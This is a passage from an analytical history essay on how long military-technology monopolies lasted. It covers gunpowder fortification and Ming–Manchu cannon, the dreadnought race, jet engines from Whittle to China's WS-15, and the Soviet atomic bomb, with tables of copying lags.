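Attackers then had to blockade a fortress or dig their way toward it. Ostend, in modern Belgium, held out for more than three years, from 1601 to 1604. But the new walls were very expensive. Siena spent so much on them in the 1550s that it had little left for an army, and it lost its independence in 1555, before the walls were finished.

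Chinese cities already had something similar by accident. Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that their walls, made of packed earth faced with brick, were often too thick for early cannon to damage, so Chinese gunmakers had no reason to make bombards as Europeans did. If he is right, the countermeasure in China came before the weapon. The protection was not complete, and it failed at Tashan and Xingshan in 1642.

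The Ming also knew of the Italian design. *The Introduction of European Fortification in the Late Ming Period* (Zheng 2017) traces its arrival to Catholic scholars around the official Xu Guangqi, who had also helped bring guns and gunners from Macau. Xu's student Sun Yuanhua, who also promoted the design, governed Dengzhou when Kong Youde's men mutinied, and the court executed Sun for the mutiny. In 1661 the Ming loyalist Zheng Chenggong attacked a fortress of this kind, the Dutch Fort Zeelandia on Taiwan, and his bombardment failed under crossfire from the fort. The siege lasted nine months and ended soon after a German sergeant deserted to him and pointed out which outlying redoubt to take.

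### Why Europe pulled ahead

China had guns first and copied foreign ones quickly, but Kenneth Chase, in *Firearms: A Global History to 1700* (2003), attributes its later weakness to geography. Early guns were heavy and slow to load. They were good for sieges and against infantry, but nearly useless for chasing horse archers across the steppe. States that bordered the steppe, such as China, spent their money on cavalry. Western Europe and Japan, which had no nomads to fight, gained more from improving guns.

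The cannon that Manchu horsemen overran in open country fit Chase's argument, but those on the walls of Ningyuan do not. The Manchus were farmers as well as riders, so they are an imperfect test. Ming armies also took guns on campaign against the Mongols and used them to defend Beijing in 1449. China faced nomads both in the centuries when it led and in those when it lagged, so their presence cannot explain why China lost the lead. Russia and the Ottomans also faced nomads, yet both became major artillery powers. Chase answers that they had European enemies too, which is reasonable but makes his rule harder to test.

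Andrade explains this pattern by how often states fought. China was at war for much of the period from the Song to the early Ming, and its guns improved. Chinese guns stagnated during the relative peace between about 1450 and 1550, while European guns got much better. During the wars of the next century and a half, China borrowed foreign technology so fast that Andrade calls the period an age of parity. China fell badly behind only during the long Qing peace from the mid-eighteenth century to the Opium War of 1839. The Ming–Manchu race fits this theory well because both states were fighting for survival and adopted a foreign gun within a few years.

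The theory explains changes over time better than differences between places. Scheidel (2017), in a review titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, points out that war was common almost everywhere before modern times. Most of it produced no comparable improvement. Eighteenth-century India is the hardest case for the theory, because its rulers fought constantly and still got their new methods from Europeans. Andrade's Chinese evidence also covers only a few long swings in one country, and much else changed during them.

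In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that military competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than others did. To identify what kind of fighting leads to better weapons, he models war as a tournament in which the winner takes the whole prize. Two rulers want a prize worth P, which could be land, trade or glory. Each pays a fixed cost b to be able to fight. Each also incurs a political cost, c₁ or c₂, for every unit of money and men he raises. His chance of winning equals his share of the total both raise.

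If c₂ is the higher of the two costs, both rulers choose to fight only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

and together they then raise P/(c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers have a political cost of 1, the threshold is 40, so they fight and raise 50 units between them. If one ruler's cost is 3, the threshold rises to 160, which is more than the prize is worth, so he stays out. The stronger ruler takes the prize unopposed, and neither has any reason to spend more. A dominant power, like China in East Asia for much of its history, therefore tends to stop the tournament. Lower political costs of mobilization make the tournament more intense. If both rulers' costs fall from 1 to 0.5, the total they raise doubles to 100.

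Spending leads to innovation because armies learn by fighting, and more fighting gives them more chances to find something better. Hoffman adds in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that this improves guns only if rulers spend the money on gunpowder weapons rather than cavalry and are free to adopt what others discover. Rulers who fought Chase's nomads needed cavalry. Western Europe met all of Hoffman's conditions for centuries, and he thinks no other region did so without interruption.

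Begovic (2016), reviewing the book, finds that the assumptions fit medieval and early modern Europe well. They are difficult to check elsewhere. Nobody recorded the value of glory or the political cost of a tax, so a historian is tempted to infer that the prize was big because rulers kept fighting for it. Hoffman has independent evidence on the results, however. In an early draft, *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?* (2006), he used prices from England, France and Germany, reasoning that if weapons get cheaper relative to other goods, their makers must be getting more productive. The prices are good evidence that European weapons improved steadily, but weaker evidence that the tournament was the reason, and there are far fewer price records from Asia. The model also assumes Europe's division into rival states of similar strength, which may be what most needs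 explaining.

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist, questions the premise that all three share. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian powers in these centuries and expanded largely by sea and with local allies. His objection is strongest for land warfare before the eighteenth century, but there was still a gap by 1839, when British guns exposed it.

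### How long the monopolies lasted

| Advantage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Powder weapons, Song over Jurchens | 1044 to between 1127 and 1221 | 80–180 years |
| Guns, China before Europe | By 1288 to 1326 | About 40 years |
| Portuguese breech-loader, before Ming copies | 1521 to 1524 | About 3 years |
| Heavy European-style cannon, Ming over Manchus | 1626 to 1631 | 5 years |
| Siege guns in Europe, until the artillery fortress | About 1450 to 1500–1530 | 50–80 years |

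The first two rows compare the earliest surviving evidence, so neither gives a true demonstration lag or fielding lag. The second row shows how long the technology took to travel between regions that were not rivals.

Only the Ming–Manchu race lets us measure all four lags, and even there we have to use the date of the battle of Ningyuan for the first Ming test and the first Ming unit, which may have come a few years earlier. The demonstration and fielding lags are then both about five years, since the Manchus cast their first gun and formed their artillery corps within weeks of each other. The parity lag is seven years if Kong Youde's defection brought the two sides level, and sixteen if parity means taking walled cities. The neutralization lag is also about five years, because the blockade of Dalinghe in 1631 removed most of the advantage of cannon on city walls. For siege guns in Europe,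 the neutralization lag is 50 to 80 years (last row), and only for places that could pay for the new walls.

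## The dreadnought battleship: copied within about three years

By 1900 the great powers carried some of their heaviest artillery on battleships, large armored warships built mainly to fight other battleships. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British fleet in December 1906, was so much stronger than earlier battleships that later ships of its type were called dreadnoughts and the older ones pre-dreadnoughts. Germany, Britain's main naval rival, had its first dreadnought in October 1909.

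Britain therefore lost its technical monopoly in less than three years, but it still had far more dreadnoughts than Germany when the two went to war in 1914.

### What the ship combined

A typical battleship of 1900 had four 12-inch guns (measured across the bore) and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets and could fire eight of them to one side. Its only other guns were light ones for driving off torpedo boats.

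The dreadnought had one size of heavy gun because crews aimed by watching where their shells splashed and correcting. By the early 1900s navies expected to fight at about 6,000 yards, partly to stay clear of torpedoes, and at that distance gunners could not easily tell a heavy shell's splash from a lighter one's. With a single size, they could use every splash to correct their aim.

*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with steam turbines, in which steam spins a bladed rotor. The piston engines in older battleships risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Battleship Design*. Turbines saved about 1,100 tons and let *Dreadnought* reach 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for most battleships. A faster fleet can catch a retreating enemy or escape from a larger one.

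Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, write that the ship had the firepower of two or three pre-dreadnoughts. This devalued every existing battleship, and Britain had the most. "Obsolete," the usual word for the older ships, is a little strong. Calouro (2022), in *Dreadnoughts and Super-Dreadnoughts*, cites a 1910 Times article that described the ship as more of an evolution than a revolution. Germany still took a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts to the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where one of them, *Pommern*, blew up with its whole crew.

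### An idea already in print

The idea of a battleship with uniform heavy guns was public. In 1903 the Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti described what he called an ideal battleship for the British fleet in *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a widely read annual. It had twelve 12-inch guns and a speed of 24 knots. Ross writes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed a ship with twelve 11-inch guns in a US naval journal, also in 1903. The naval history site Naval Gazing traces American thinking on the subject to 1901. In January 1901 the British admiral Sir John Fisher was already writing privately about a turbine-driven battleship with "equal gunfire all round."

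Other navies were working on all-big-gun battleships before *Dreadnought* existed. Japan began building *Satsuma* in May 1905, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, the Japanese planned twelve 12-inch guns but ran short of barrels, and finished the ship with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns. The Americans began design work in 1904 but did not order their ships until March 1906. In Germany, Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a design with eight 11-inch guns in March 1905, to match the pre-dreadnoughts that Britain was then building.

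Fisher, who became First Sea Lord (the professional head of the Royal Navy) in October 1904, beat other navies to this type of ship by building quickly. Portsmouth Dockyard stockpiled material and prefabricated parts for months before it formally laid the ship down, then put up to 3,000 men on a 69-hour week. *Dreadnought* went to sea for trials a year and a day after the official start. The yard also screened the ship from view. Sir William White, a former chief designer of British warships, thought the secrecy pointless because nobody could hide such a large ship from professionals.

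| Country | Ship | Laid down | Entered service | Fielding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | *Dreadnought* | October 1905 | December 1906 | – |
| Germany | *Nassau* | July 1907 | October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| United States | *Michigan* | December 1906 | January 1910 | 3 years 1 month |
| Brazil | *Minas Geraes* | April 1907 | January 1910 | 3 years 1 month |
| Japan | *Satsuma* (mixed guns) | May 1905 | March 1910 | 3 years 3 months |
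| Japan | *Kawachi* | April 1909 | March 1912 | 5 years 3 months |

*Nassau* entered service 34 months after *Dreadnought*. The German yard started about 22 months later and took 12 months longer to build the ship. The Germans spent much of this time revising their own all-big-gun design and getting money for the ship, bigger docks, and a wider canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. They had that design before the British laid down *Dreadnought*, so they can have spent very little of the time working out a British secret.

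Brazil bought *Minas Geraes* and a sister ship from British companies. It got its first dreadnought in the same month as the United States, which built its own. Brazil was not a rival of Britain, so the purchase does not count as the end of Britain's monopoly, but it shows how little Britain did to keep the design to itself once HMS *Dreadnought* was at sea.

### Copies without turbines

The first German, American and Brazilian dreadnoughts all had piston engines. In 1905 the German navy's construction office advised against turbines for heavy warships because of the cost. Parsons, the British company that controlled the technology, wanted a royalty of a million marks per engine, and German firms could not make turbines on a large scale until 1910.

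*Nassau*'s piston engines took up space that the designers needed for ammunition, so they spread six turrets around the hull instead of putting most of them along the middle. As a result, the ship needed twelve guns to fire eight to one side, which *Dreadnought* could do with ten. The German guns were also an inch smaller in bore. Still, *Nassau* reached 20 knots in service and was only slightly slower than the British ship.

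The first foreign battleship with both uniform heavy guns and turbines was the American *North Dakota*, in April 1910. Germany's first was *Kaiser*, in 1912, with ten 12-inch guns and a speed of 21 knots. Germany therefore took less than three years to copy the guns but nearly six to field a battleship with both features.

### How well Germany caught up

Gilli and Gilli argue that complex modern weapons are harder to copy than older ones, and they contrast Germany's quick success in copying the dreadnought with China's slower effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They emphasize Germany's disadvantages. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience in building its own. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition that paid for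 the fleet. The navy therefore halted research on turbines, long-range guns and fire-control instruments, which help gunners aim at a moving ship. Until 1910 it designed those instruments for ranges of only about 6,000 yards.

Germany also had limited access to British know-how. Tirpitz persuaded a British company to open a turbine plant in Germany, but did not promote the transfer of its skills to German firms. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany still copied the dreadnought in three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. The German navy also tested its new fire-control equipment against a set from a leading British maker and found they performed about equally.

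Germany was probably less backward than this account suggests, more a near-equal that was slow to commit than a novice that learned quickly. As evidence that Germany was catching up, Gilli and Gilli note that six inches of armor from the German firm Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of Harvey plate, an earlier type that a British company made. But the British had already adopted the German process and used Krupp-type armor on *Dreadnought*, so Germany had been ahead in armor from the start. Gilli and Gilli also say that German yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905, which is hard to reconcile with the Kaiser's approval of an all-big-gun design that March.

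Gilli and Gilli draw their combat evidence from the Battle of Jutland, the largest fleet action of the First World War, which began on May 31, 1916. The British scored 117 hits, or 2.45 percent of the shells they fired, and the Germans scored 83, or 2.3 percent. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the two fleets' technology was generally on par.

The hit rates are weaker evidence than they look. They imply that the British fired about 4,800 shells and the Germans about 3,600. With so few hits, chance could easily hide a true difference of half a percentage point in either direction. The totals also combine different periods. In the first hour or so, the Germans scored 44 hits on the largest British ships and took 20. That evening, in about 25 minutes, the British scored 37 and took two. Gilli and Gilli attribute the British improvement to better drill, tactics and experience. The change in the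 fleets' positions probably mattered at least as much, because by evening the German ships were steaming into the concentrated fire of the main British line.

Hit rates also don't measure the damage each hit did. British armor-piercing shells often burst outside German armor instead of going through it. Three British battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns, more speed and thinner armor) blew up, one of them after about five hits. Germany lost one battlecruiser. Britain did have larger guns, with 15-inch guns on its newest battleships, while the largest on any German ship there were 12-inch.

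Jutland therefore supports rough parity, with each side better at some things. But it was fought almost ten years after *Dreadnought* entered service, so it cannot show that Germany had caught up within three to five years. The turbines and the fire-control trials are better evidence that Germany caught up early, and *Kaiser* was the first German battleship to combine all the elements.

### The lead in numbers

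Britain used its head start to build more ships. For more than two years *Dreadnought* was the only battleship of its kind in service, but by the time *Nassau* appeared, Britain had four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers. In August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online. At Jutland, Britain had 37 and Germany had 21.

This lead depended on shipyards and money, which Germany could not copy as it could a ship's design. Ross explains that British policy had long been to order at least four large armored ships a year. These regular orders kept the plant and workers in British yards busy, so the yards built such ships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. When Germany seemed to be speeding up its shipbuilding in 1909, Parliament paid for eight ships in a single year. Germany was as industrialized as Britain but also needed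 a large army, and it cut its naval budgets as war with France and Russia became more likely.

In the end, numbers mattered more than the quality of individual ships. At Jutland, the Germans sank nearly twice the tonnage they lost, 115,000 tons to 62,000. But afterward Britain still had 23 dreadnoughts and four battlecruisers able to fight, while Germany had ten dreadnoughts, and the British blockade of Germany continued.

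### Whether Britain should have gone first

Critics have long accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's advantage in pre-dreadnoughts and letting Germany start again on nearly equal terms. The historian John Brooks argues a version of this in *"Dreadnought": Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007). Britain had usually let other navies take the risks of innovation and then outbuilt them. Brooks thinks Britain should have kept improving its pre-dreadnoughts, which would have delayed the next round of the arms race.

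The building times support him. British yards normally built a large warship in two years. If Britain had waited until Germany laid down *Nassau* in July 1907, it could have had a comparable ship at sea by the summer of 1909, slightly before *Nassau*. But the government would have needed a finished design ready in advance and accurate intelligence about German yards. Waiting would also have gained Britain only a few years, because the American and German ships would have devalued its older battleships by 1910 anyway.

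Ross thinks Brooks starts from the wrong ship. Fisher believed that torpedoes and submarines were making battleships too vulnerable. He wanted submarines to defend Britain and fast battlecruisers to defend its empire and trade. The 1905–06 budget paid for three battlecruisers and only one battleship, *Dreadnought*. In Ross's view, Fisher meant it mainly as a demonstration of turbines and uniform guns. He could hurry it because it was being built in a naval dockyard he knew well, while the private companies building the battlecruisers were slower.

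The plan backfired. *Dreadnought* was ready about two years before the first battlecruiser, and Fisher had promoted it so hard that the public and the navy wanted more. In January 1906 a committee he had picked recommended that all the next armored ships be battleships of the *Dreadnought* type.

Ross's account explains why Fisher built the ship, and why he saw no point in ordering more slow pre-dreadnoughts alongside fast battlecruisers. It does not answer Brooks's question of whether Britain gained by moving first. Britain probably gained little and lost little. The Kaiser had already approved a ship of this type, so Fisher cannot have introduced Germany to it, though he may well have made the race faster and more expensive. Britain entered the race with the best yards and a lead of seven ships to none, and never lost that lead.

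### Length on the four clocks

The demonstration lag was about three years, from *Dreadnought*'s sea trials in October 1906 to *Nassau*'s in the autumn of 1909. The fielding lag was two years and ten months. The parity lag was about six years if the rival ship needed turbines as well as uniform heavy guns. Germany never had as many dreadnoughts as Britain, but parity requires only a useful number of them, and Germany had enough to keep most of the British fleet in the North Sea.

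The neutralization lag is hard to measure because the countermeasures, mainly torpedoes and mines, were older than the ship. British battlecruisers first used their guns effectively in August 1914, when they sank German cruisers off Heligoland. Two years later, the danger from submarines and mines was keeping the British battle fleet out of the southern North Sea. That gives a lag of about two years for operations close to an enemy coast. The countermeasures had not worked against the blockade, which the fleet supported from a distance, by the time the war ended.

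## Jet engines: invented twice, then captured and sold

A jet engine draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward. Germany took longer to copy the dreadnought's turbines than any other part of the ship, and turbines are also the hardest part of a jet engine to make well.

Britain and Germany developed jets separately, and both had jet fighters in action in July 1944. The Soviet Union flew its first jets in 1946 with captured German engines. By 1949 it had one of the best fighters in the world, the MiG-15, powered by a copy of an engine that Britain had sold it. China has found modern fighter engines much harder to match, and in December 2026 it was still unclear how many of its fighters had the newest engine.

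### Two inventors

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry was not interested, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 rather than pay a £5 fee. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, began work a few years later but found a backer in the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had experimental engines running in 1937. Ohain's flew first, in the Heinkel He 178 on August 27, 1939, and Whittle's followed in the Gloster E.28/39 on May 15, 1941. Anyone in Germany could have read Whittle's patent, but historians generally consider the two inventions independent. A third designer, Arkhip Lyulka, was working on a jet engine in the Soviet Union until the German invasion of 1941 interrupted him.

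Germany's 21-month lead had almost disappeared by the time either country had a jet fighter. A German test unit received the Messerschmitt Me 262 in April 1944 and was attacking Allied aircraft by late July. The first British squadron with the Gloster Meteor also went into action in July, according to Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!*, a Canadian museum article about jet-powered snow blowers.

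So while Germany was the only country flying jets, its jet was a research aircraft with no military use. The Me 262 was a much better fighter than the first Meteors, though. It was about 100 miles an hour faster than the best Allied propeller fighters, while the first Meteors were no faster than the propeller fighters. If the capability is defined as a jet that can outrun any propeller aircraft, Germany had a monopoly for at least several months from the summer of 1944. It gained little from this, because it was short of fuel and trained pilots, and Allied fighters learned to catch the jets as they took off and landed.

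Britain also gave the United States one of Whittle's engines and a set of drawings in October 1941. An American jet flew a year later, so a strong industrial country could copy an early jet engine in about twelve months with the innovator's help.

### Captured engines and engineers

In 1945 the Soviet government ordered its designers to build fighters around the Junkers and BMW engines its troops had found in Germany. Two of these, the Yak-15 and the MiG-9, first flew on April 24, 1946. Soviet factories also put both engines into production. But they were poor engines to copy. The Junkers gave about 2,000 pounds of thrust and often wore out after 10 to 25 hours of running, partly because wartime Germany had lacked the metals for heat-resistant alloys.

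In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists, many of them aircraft and engine engineers, and took them and their families to the Soviet Union. One group, at Kuibyshev on the Volga, worked on large engines for years and helped develop the turboprop (a jet engine that drives a propeller) for the Tu-95 bomber. Their work came too late for the first Soviet jets, and the MiG-15 got its engine from Britain.

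### Fifty-five British engines

In the spring of 1946, the Soviets asked Britain for two Rolls-Royce engines, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and for the right to manufacture them. The Nene gave 5,000 pounds of thrust, two and a half times as much as the Junkers. "What fool will sell us his secrets?" Stalin supposedly asked, according to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*.

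Britain refused to sell the manufacturing rights, which it classed as secret. At first it also withheld an export license for the engines on security grounds, but it gave way under Soviet pressure. It allowed the sale of 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament. The Soviets also bought 30 Derwents, for a total of 55 engines. Britain banned further exports in March 1948.

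The Labour government explained in Hansard (1948) that the Nene was on the "open list" of equipment that was no longer secret, and that refusing a license would have gone against general export policy. Britain also needed money to repay its wartime debts to the United States, and some ministers still hoped for good relations with Moscow. The National Interest adds that Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, seems not to have grasped how quickly those relations were getting worse.

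In 1953 George Wigg, a Labour member of Parliament, offered a subtler justification for the sale. He suggested that without the Nene the Soviets might have developed captured German designs, with unknown results. A version of this argument held that the sale had drawn them away from axial-flow engines. An axial compressor pushes air straight back through rows of blades, while the Nene's centrifugal compressor flung it outward from a spinning disk. Axial engines are slimmer and became the standard type for fighters. But A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the Conservative government that succeeded Labour's, told Parliament he could find no sign that anyone had advised the sale for this purpose or that the Soviets had cut back their axial work. The argument looks like an excuse invented after the MiG-15 appeared.

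### The copy

The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that the Soviets received technical documentation with the engines, but British ministers insisted that drawings and manufacturing data stayed secret. Both accounts could be right if the documents were manuals for running and maintaining the engines.

Soviet engineers measured the parts and made metric drawings fairly quickly, but they had more trouble with the metal. The Derwent's turbine used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. A turbine blade that stretches can eventually hit its casing. The Soviets found an alloy that withstood heat as well as Nimonic, but it still crept. Uneven burning also cracked the combustion chambers. Even so, they were testing a copy of the Derwent by December 31, 1947, within about a year of the first British deliveries.

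The MiG-15 had made its first flight the day before, with an imported Nene. By October 1949 it was in Soviet fighter squadrons, and factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity, according to Low in Hansard (1953). The Soviet Union had bought 25 Nenes, and it went on to build more than 13,000 MiG-15s.

The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed every straight-winged jet there, including the US Navy's Panther. The Panther also had a Nene engine, built in America under license. On November 9, a Panther shot down a MiG-15 in one of the first fights between jets, and both planes used versions of the same British engine. The American F-86 Sabre, which had swept wings like the MiG's, arrived in December and could fight it on roughly equal terms.

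The air minister Nigel Birch told Parliament that British experts had examined captured parts and found that the Soviet engines were copies of the Nene, some with more thrust than the original (Hansard, 1951). The Labour member Arthur Woodburn objected that government experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the British engines, but the captured parts were better evidence than that prediction.

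### How much time the sale saved

Duncan Sandys, the minister responsible for military supply, told Parliament that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Low, who worked in the same ministry, put the lead at about five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949. Their figures therefore amount to one estimate, and both men wanted to embarrass the Labour Party.

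The dates still make it plausible. The first British and Soviet jet flights were almost exactly five years apart, which matches Low's figure for 1946. In 1953 the Soviets finished testing one of their first fighter engines that owed nothing to German or British designs, and it had slightly more thrust than the Nene. If they would otherwise have had to wait for that engine, the sale saved them nearly four years. But without the Nene they would probably have worked faster on their own designs, so two years is a reasonable guess.

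The Soviets did not catch up with everything Rolls-Royce was doing. The Spectator (1953) reported that British manufacturers were already abandoning centrifugal engines like the Nene. Wigg called the Nene obsolete and argued that the real secret was the know-how, which a buyer could not get from the engine itself. He was wrong about the Nene, but his argument applies much better to later engines.

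### Why later engines are harder to copy

Most modern fighters use turbofans, jet engines with a large fan at the front that sends some of the air around the core. In the most powerful ones, the gas entering the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Air flowing through tiny passages inside each blade keeps it from melting. Makers cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal creeps most easily along the boundaries between crystals. A rival can cut up a captured blade to learn its shape and chemistry, but it still has to work out how to cast thousands of them without flaws.

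The parts must also fit very closely. In a turbofan, a variation of a tenth of a millimeter in one dimension can affect how the whole system works, according to an engineering source that Gilli and Gilli cite. They contrast today's engines, which only a handful of companies can make, with those of the 1900s and 1910s, which self-taught people could design and build in their own repair shops.

The engine also has to be reliable. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli write that even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force making 40,000 flights a year would expect about 40 engine failures a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. Some faults appear only after hundreds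 or thousands of hours of wear, and a redesigned part has to repeat much of the testing. A country with more money can test more engines at once, but each engine still takes just as long to age in normal use. Much of what engineers learn from this testing is tacit knowledge, which can't be acquired by stealing the drawings.

### China's WS-10 and WS-15

China's jet engine industry started by building an improved Soviet version of the Nene under license. Its modern turbofan, the WS-10 or Taihang, took far longer. Chinese engineers began work on it in the 1980s, and from 1992 they could also study the Russian AL-31, a comparable engine that came with the Su-27 fighters China bought. Yet when China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011, it had Russian engines. China first displayed J-20s with Chinese engines in September 2021 (Yeo, 2021, *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter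 jet*). That was more than thirty years after the WS-10 program began, whereas the Soviets had copied the Nene in about three.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the engines. The Soviet Union of 1946 had just spent a world war mass-producing aircraft engines, while China in the 1980s was poor and had much less experience. But China kept buying Russian engines long after it became rich, so poverty explains only part of the delay.

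China has made clear progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019. They cited the J-15, a carrier fighter so underpowered that it had to take off with half its fuel or half its missiles. Early J-15s used Russian engines. In December 2026, a J-15T from an operational unit appeared at the Zhuhai air show with a naval version of the Chinese WS-10, built to withstand salt air and catapult launches, according to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (2026). China's J-10C and J-16 fighters also use the WS-10, so China no longer depends on Russia for engines in its main new fighters.

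The WS-15 engine is supposed to let the J-20 supercruise, or sustain supersonic flight without using the afterburner, which burns a lot of fuel. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports a goal of 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest versions of the WS-10. A prototype of the improved J-20A reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023.

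Reports on the WS-15's status in December 2026 conflict. A Chinese military commentator quoted by China.com (2026) said that the J-20A had the new engine. Newdick identified the engines on the two J-20As seen at Zhuhai as WS-10s from the shape of their nozzles. This is better evidence about those two aircraft, but other J-20As may have the WS-15. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may think the latest WS-10 is good enough.

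Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that at the same show China's state engine company presented the Tianshan, a high-thrust engine with single-crystal turbine blades and digital controls. The state broadcaster CCTV News (2026) said it was already in advanced Chinese fighters. Neither report called it the WS-15. The company displayed it alongside the Taihang, so it is a separate engine, and the WS-15 is the obvious candidate. Even if it is the WS-15, a few aircraft with the engine would not show that China can produce it reliably in large numbers.

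### Length on the four clocks

The WS-15's American counterpart is the F119, which first flew in 1990 and entered service with the F-22 fighter in 2005.

| Contest | Demonstration lag | Fielding lag | Parity lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jets, Germany over Britain | 21 months (1939–1941) | About 3 months (1944) | Unclear when the war ended |
| First jets, Britain over the Soviet Union | 5 years (1941–1946) | About 3 years (1944–1947) | About 5 years (1944–1949) |
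| Supercruise engines, United States over China | About 33 years (1990–2023) | About 21 years, or still running | At least 21 years, probably still running |

The basic jet engine thus spread to a determined rival in about five years, while the best engines stayed with a few producers for decades. The entry in the last row depends on what China discloses as well as what it can build. If the Tianshan is the WS-15 and is in ordinary squadrons, China's lag behind the United States in fielding such an engine has ended. Otherwise the case is censored, meaning that the lag continues and its final length is unknown.

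The neutralization lag cannot be measured for any of the three because no countermeasure has removed the general advantage of jet propulsion. Allied pilots found ways to fight the Me 262, but those worked against one aircraft with a long, slow landing approach.

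## Atomic and hydrogen bombs: four years, then less

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light atoms join together, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949, just over four years later.

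The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets took either nine months or three years to match it, depending on which of their tests counts.

### Four years from a late start

Soviet leaders knew about the atomic bomb long before Hiroshima. In the fall of 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022).

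The spies sent much more over the next two years, but Soviet leaders still felt no urgency on the eve of the first American test, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Hiroshima changed that, and Stalin began a crash program the same month, in a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

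The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb four years after its crash program began. The physicist Rudolf Peierls pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that America's wartime Manhattan Project had taken about as long. The American monopoly lasted roughly as long as the Soviet program because the Soviets did not start in earnest until they had seen the bomb used.

### What people expected

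Most American forecasts overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, collect many of them. The forecast by Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, comes from Time's *World War III Preview*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Too late by |
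|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11–16 years |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | 1949 | Correct |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | Up to 4 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least 3 years |
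| CIA | August 1949 | Probably mid-1953 | About 4 years |

President Truman, according to Houghton (2014), in *Industrial Hubris*, thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, but his forecast was one of the worst. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected a longer monopoly. Groves knew how much industry the work required. Unlike most other forecasters, he also knew that an Anglo-American trust he had set up controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He was right that uranium and industry would hold the Soviets back more than physics would. But he based his forecast on what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions, while Stalin used prison labor, took factories from Eastern Europe and gave the bomb priority over feeding and housing people.

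The physicists' estimates of how long the atomic monopoly would last were closer because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. They were also partly lucky, since many of them thought the physics was the real secret.

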